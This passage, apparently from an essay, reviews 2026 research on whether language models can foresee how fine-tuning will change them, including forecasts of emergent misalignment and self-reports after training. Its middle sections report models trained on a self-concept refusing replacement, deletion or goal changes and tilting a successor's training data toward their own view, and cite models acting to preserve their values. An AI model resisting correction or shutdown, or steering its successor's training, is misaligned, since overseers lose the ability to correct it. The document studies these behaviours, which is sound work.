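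Asking a model about itself had one consistent effect. Where a high rate of a behaviour was harmful, models put their own rate 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for AI agents in general. They seemed to start from their estimate for the average agent and adjust it in their own favour.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated the 2024 training on a newer Llama, its accuracy at predicting single replies rose from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent. But its predictions of its own tendencies barely changed, with a correlation of 0.18 before training and 0.19 after. They hypothesise that the calculation producing a short reply already contains the information needed to predict it. How often a model gives way across hundreds of conversations depends on all its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and no single calculation contains that rate. A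 new goal would mostly show up in such tendencies, so success at predicting single replies is weak evidence that a model could foresee a new goal.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, asked how well models can predict the effect of editing a prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the variables "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in one of 30 attempts. They collected thousands of cases like this and fine-tuned each of two models to predict whether an edit would change its own behaviour.

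Both models improved substantially, even on conversations from a new source, and became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that saw the same conversations. But when the researchers trained two small models on data about themselves and about each other, each model predicted its own behaviour only as accurately as the other model did. The training had apparently taught them what such edits do without drawing on any private knowledge of themselves.

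Editing a prompt also doesn't change the model itself. The nurse could correctly predict that she would get up sooner if the man were in the nearest bed, and still not know what she would do on the drug.

### Describing behaviour that has changed

Binder and colleagues tested whether a model's predictions about itself change when its behaviour does. They took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it again on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed how it answered, but none of the new examples asked it to predict anything. On new prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time. Its predictions had partly followed the change, although most were still wrong.

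Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, had more success with a narrower task. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer attached and trained them to say whether their answer would change if the suggestion were removed. The correct responses for this training came from an early snapshot of each model. The training shifted the model's behaviour a little, which left some of those responses out of date. Where the old and new behaviour made different responses correct, the trained model gave the one that matched its new behaviour 79 per cent of the time. In similar tests, the figure was 82 per cent for verdicts on quarrels described on Reddit and 63 per cent for refusals of requests.

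This worked only if the researchers also penalised the model for drifting away from its original answers. Without the penalty, its behaviour changed more, and its explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. The penalty works by keeping changes small, which raises doubt about whether a model could describe a large change in its goals. However, Guo and colleagues report that explanations still matched the model's behaviour when they added other training that changed it.

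Blandfort and Pawar found a further difficulty when they fine-tuned models on records of the models' own tendencies. The models learned to report the records, but the training also changed the tendencies. Suppose a model agrees with users 60 per cent of the time, and training it to report 60 per cent makes it agree 70 per cent of the time. Its report is then accurate only about the model before training. Training the original model to report 70 per cent instead might make it agree 72 per cent of the time. The report becomes accurate only at a fixed point, where training the original model to report a rate produces a model that agrees with users at that rate.

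Some models reach the fixed point faster than others. A single round of training moved one Llama model's tendency to agree about five times as far as it moved a Gemma model's. The Gemma model nearly reached the fixed point, while the Llama model still partly described its old behaviour. People can also do this. If the ward sister praised the nurse for getting up six times a night, the nurse might start getting up eight times and still tell people it was six.

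### Forecasting what training would do

In all these experiments, the model described the effects of training that had already happened. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts instead. It started from emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues described in 2025. In this effect, fine-tuning a model on examples with one narrow flaw makes it misbehave much more broadly. For example, training on flattering business advice might also make a model more deceptive. People who read the training data often can't tell whether this will happen.

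A forecaster in the study estimated how likely it was that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would increase a particular kind of misbehaviour. It saw 100 examples from the dataset, a definition of the misbehaviour with ten sample test questions, and a description of the model, including how often it already misbehaved. Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model and gave it 200 multiple-choice questions. In one, a financial adviser wants to put all his savings into high-risk investments, and the bad answer congratulates him on his instincts. A rise in misbehaviour counted as an increase only if it was statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless training causes.

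The researchers also had the models forecast the effects of their own fine-tuning, using the same prompt as for outside forecasters. They scored each forecaster by the chance that it gave a higher probability to a random case where the misbehaviour increased than to a random case where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| The model about to undergo the training | 0.448 |
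| Leading models, asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| A model fine-tuned on earlier cases | 0.682 |
| A formula combining four measurements | 0.801 |

The self-forecasts were slightly worse than guessing. There were 426 test cases, and misbehaviour increased in about 22 per cent of them. Even if the cases were independent, guessing would score at least this far from 0.5 about one time in eight, so the models may not have been systematically wrong. But the study gives no evidence that they could predict how the training would change their behaviour.

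The models forecasting their own training were weaker than the outside forecasters, and Chen and colleagues point out that they may just have been worse at forecasting in general. The result therefore doesn't show that they lacked special knowledge about themselves. A fairer comparison would have two equally capable models forecast both their own and each other's training, as Binder and colleagues did with present behaviour.

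The most accurate forecaster was a formula that used four measurements: how often the misbehaviour had increased in earlier experiments, how often the model already chose the bad answer, a rating of how consistently the dataset pushed towards that misbehaviour, and the highest such rating the dataset received for any kind of misbehaviour. The ratings were based on a report by an AI auditor that had searched the data. The formula relied almost entirely on the highest rating, which makes sense if a strong push towards one kind of misbehaviour tends to increase other kinds too.

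The model's existing rate of bad answers was the only predictor specific to the model itself, and it was a weak one. Differences between datasets mattered more than differences between models, so even a model that knew itself very well might have had little to add to a careful reading of the data. The same could be true of the nurse. If the drug removed concern from everyone who took it, she would learn more from reading the leaflet than from examining her own motives, though she would still need to know which of her trips depended on concern.

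Chen and colleagues tested the formula only on fine-tuning with datasets of 1,000 examples, and multiple-choice answers are only a proxy for behaviour. When they used the formula's measurements to remove bad examples from training data, the resulting models often did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

### Predicting how one value affects the others

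A developer may also want to know what else will change when training strengthens a desirable value. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They fine-tuned separate copies of four open models, each on one value, and tested each copy on the other values in situations where two values conflicted.

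They measure the effect as the share of the possible increase or decrease that happened. If a model acts on honesty in 60 per cent of the relevant situations and training it to be more tactful raises this to 80 per cent, the effect is (0.8 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. If the training lowers it to 30 per cent instead, the effect is (0.3 − 0.6) ÷ 0.6 = −0.5.

The researchers then tried to predict these effects before the training. They first compared the written descriptions of the values, assuming that values with similar descriptions would rise and fall together. This barely predicted the effects, with a correlation of 0.05. Comparing the model's internal activity worked much better. One such method, persona vectors (2025), takes the model's average internal activity while it processes replies that support a value and subtracts the average for replies that oppose it. If the results for two values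 are similar, training on one should affect the other. The best methods that used internal activity reached a correlation of 0.45, out of a possible maximum of about 0.89 for such comparisons.

This leaves much of the variation unexplained, but it suggests that someone predicting a value change should look at what the value does in particular cases and pay little attention to its name. For example, "concern for strangers" and "kindness to one's sister" sound related, but the nurse might lose one and keep the other entirely.

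The patterns of similarity were much alike across models, with an average correlation of 0.84. An outsider could therefore learn something about how one model's values are connected by studying another model, and the first model would have no obvious advantage in predicting its own changed behaviour.

### Refusing changes to whatever "I" means

A model can refuse a change without predicting anything about it. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, fine-tuned five open models to give different answers about what "I" refers to. Some versions learned to say they were their weights, and others that they were the running process, the model family, their goal or their preferences. Each version was trained on 1,200 short dialogues. The researchers removed any dialogues that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgement, so the versions were taught what would count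 as their end but not that it would be bad.

They then described a maintainer who proposed to end one of these things permanently, and asked each version whether it approved. This is how much more often the versions refused than the original models did, when the proposal concerned whatever they had learned to call "I":

| What "I" referred to | The proposal | Rise in refusals (percentage points) |
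|---|---|---|
| Weights | Replace them and delete every copy | 45 |
| Running process | End it and start another | 52 |
| Model family | Retire the whole series | 27 |
| Goal | Replace it with a different goal | 8 |
| Preferences | Replace them with a different set | 24 |

Refusals fell in 14 of the 20 remaining combinations, for example when a version that identified with its weights was asked about a change of goal.

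Whether the goal result looks small depends on the question. When Hao and Ho asked which features the model would carry over to a new system, versions that identified with their goal put it first 46 points more often than the original models did. For preferences, the rise was only 4 points. The models therefore look more attached to their goals on this question, though they look more attached to their preferences on the other one.

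All these answers are stated choices in imaginary scenarios. The models picked from labelled options, had no tools and couldn't affect their own training. Hao and Ho trained each version only once, so they don't know how much the results would vary between training runs. In other experiments, including those of Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues in 2024, models acted in ways that tended to preserve their existing values.

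Omohundro's argument doesn't explain the rise in refusals very well, because it depends on the system predicting the new goal's consequences. The dialogues contained no information about those consequences, and in the scenarios the system would do its work equally well either way. The versions differed only in what they had learned to call "I". People do something similar when they decline pills that would make them kinder because they see kindness as part of who they are. So developers can't assume that a model that refuses a change has foreseen something bad.

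### Approval that training produced

The nurse's contentment on the drug would be no evidence that she was right to take it, and developers of language models face the same problem on a larger scale. A company may write down the values it wants, train a model on the document, and then ask the model whether it agrees. If the training would have produced agreement with almost any document, the model's agreement is very weak evidence that the values in this one are good.

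Another of Hao and Ho's scenarios shows how closely approval can follow training. Each version had to prepare the training data for a successor. The data gave equal shares to six accounts of what "I" refers to, and the version could keep them equal or raise one to half. In 67 to 88 per cent of their responses, the versions raised the share of the account they had been taught. They had all started as the same five models, and the researchers could decide which account each would favour by choosing which to teach it. Someone who consulted only one version might have mistaken this trained preference for a considered opinion.

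The choice concerned a description of the self, which is not quite a moral value. Some versions may also have favoured their own account because they treated the successor as their continuation, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Versions that identified with a running process raised their own account in 69 per cent of their responses, even though no successor could be the same process.

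Training can also change how often a model expresses needs of its own. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) compared models trained towards believing they were worthless with models trained towards believing they were worthy. In four of the five sets of models, the "worthless" ones were 12.5 to 15.3 percentage points less likely to state a need of their own. If a developer gave a model the "worthless" training, then proposed to replace its goals, and the model didn't object, the reason might be that the change was harmless or that the earlier training had made the model less likely to object to anything.

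Comparing the preferences of several versions of a model should give better evidence than asking one version. Suppose a company drew up four lists of values and trained a separate copy of a model on each. If every copy preferred its own list, no list would come out ahead. If three of the four preferred list A, training on that list couldn't explain the whole result, because only one copy had been trained on it. The original model might still have favoured list A because of its earlier training data, so the company would want to repeat the test with an unrelated model.

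Disagreement can be informative too. If a model was trained to endorse a document, that training is less likely to explain an objection to one paragraph than an endorsement. If the model gives a reason for the objection, the company can check it without relying on the model's opinion of itself. For example, if the model says that two rules conflict whenever a user asks for medical advice, somebody can read the rules to see whether they do.

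### Which human limits carry over

The nurse had trouble imagining life on the drug because she had to use her own reactions to do it. Predicting the effects of fine-tuning doesn't have to involve that kind of imagination. The formula that did best in Chen and colleagues' study takes four numbers and returns a probability, without imagining being deceptive. A language model might likewise predict from a dataset alone that it would become more deceptive, much as the hospital engineer predicts what will happen if the call bells fail. It doesn't have to take up the point of view of the model it would become, so the argument about background values is no reason to think the prediction would fail.

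Language models may well share some other human errors. The Llama model that kept describing its former self resembles a person with projection bias, though its change had already happened. We don't know whether models also underestimate a change in advance, because the score in the forecasting study depends only on the order of the probabilities. A model that halved all of them would get the same score. The flattering reports resemble the errors of the American students who failed to foresee their own decline. A model that answers "I would not do that" when asked how it would act after a change of goals may be making the same error.

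Language models are easier to test than the nurse because their developers can copy them. A developer can fine-tune a copy, watch what it does and delete it, without changing the original. If the nurse tried the drug for a week, the doctor would have to choose between asking for her verdict on the fifth day, while she was taking it, and on the eighth, after she had stopped. If he could copy her, he could ask the changed and unchanged versions on the same afternoon, and have someone else measure how long the patients waited.

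Forecasts are still needed even though models can be copied. Chen and colleagues want them partly because training and testing every candidate is slow and expensive, and because finding out by experiment that some data makes a model dangerous requires building a dangerous model. The tests may also differ from the situations that matter. Blandfort and Pawar tried to predict models' behaviour by watching them in newly written scenarios that resembled the real evaluations. The correlation averaged only 0.14, though it reached 0.56 for an evaluation of harmful behaviour by models acting on their own.

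Even a good test leaves the copy and the original with different goals. The designers of a chess player for a children's club could train a copy to aim for close games, let it play for a month and count how many children came back. Even if many did, the original would still reject the change because it scores only wins.
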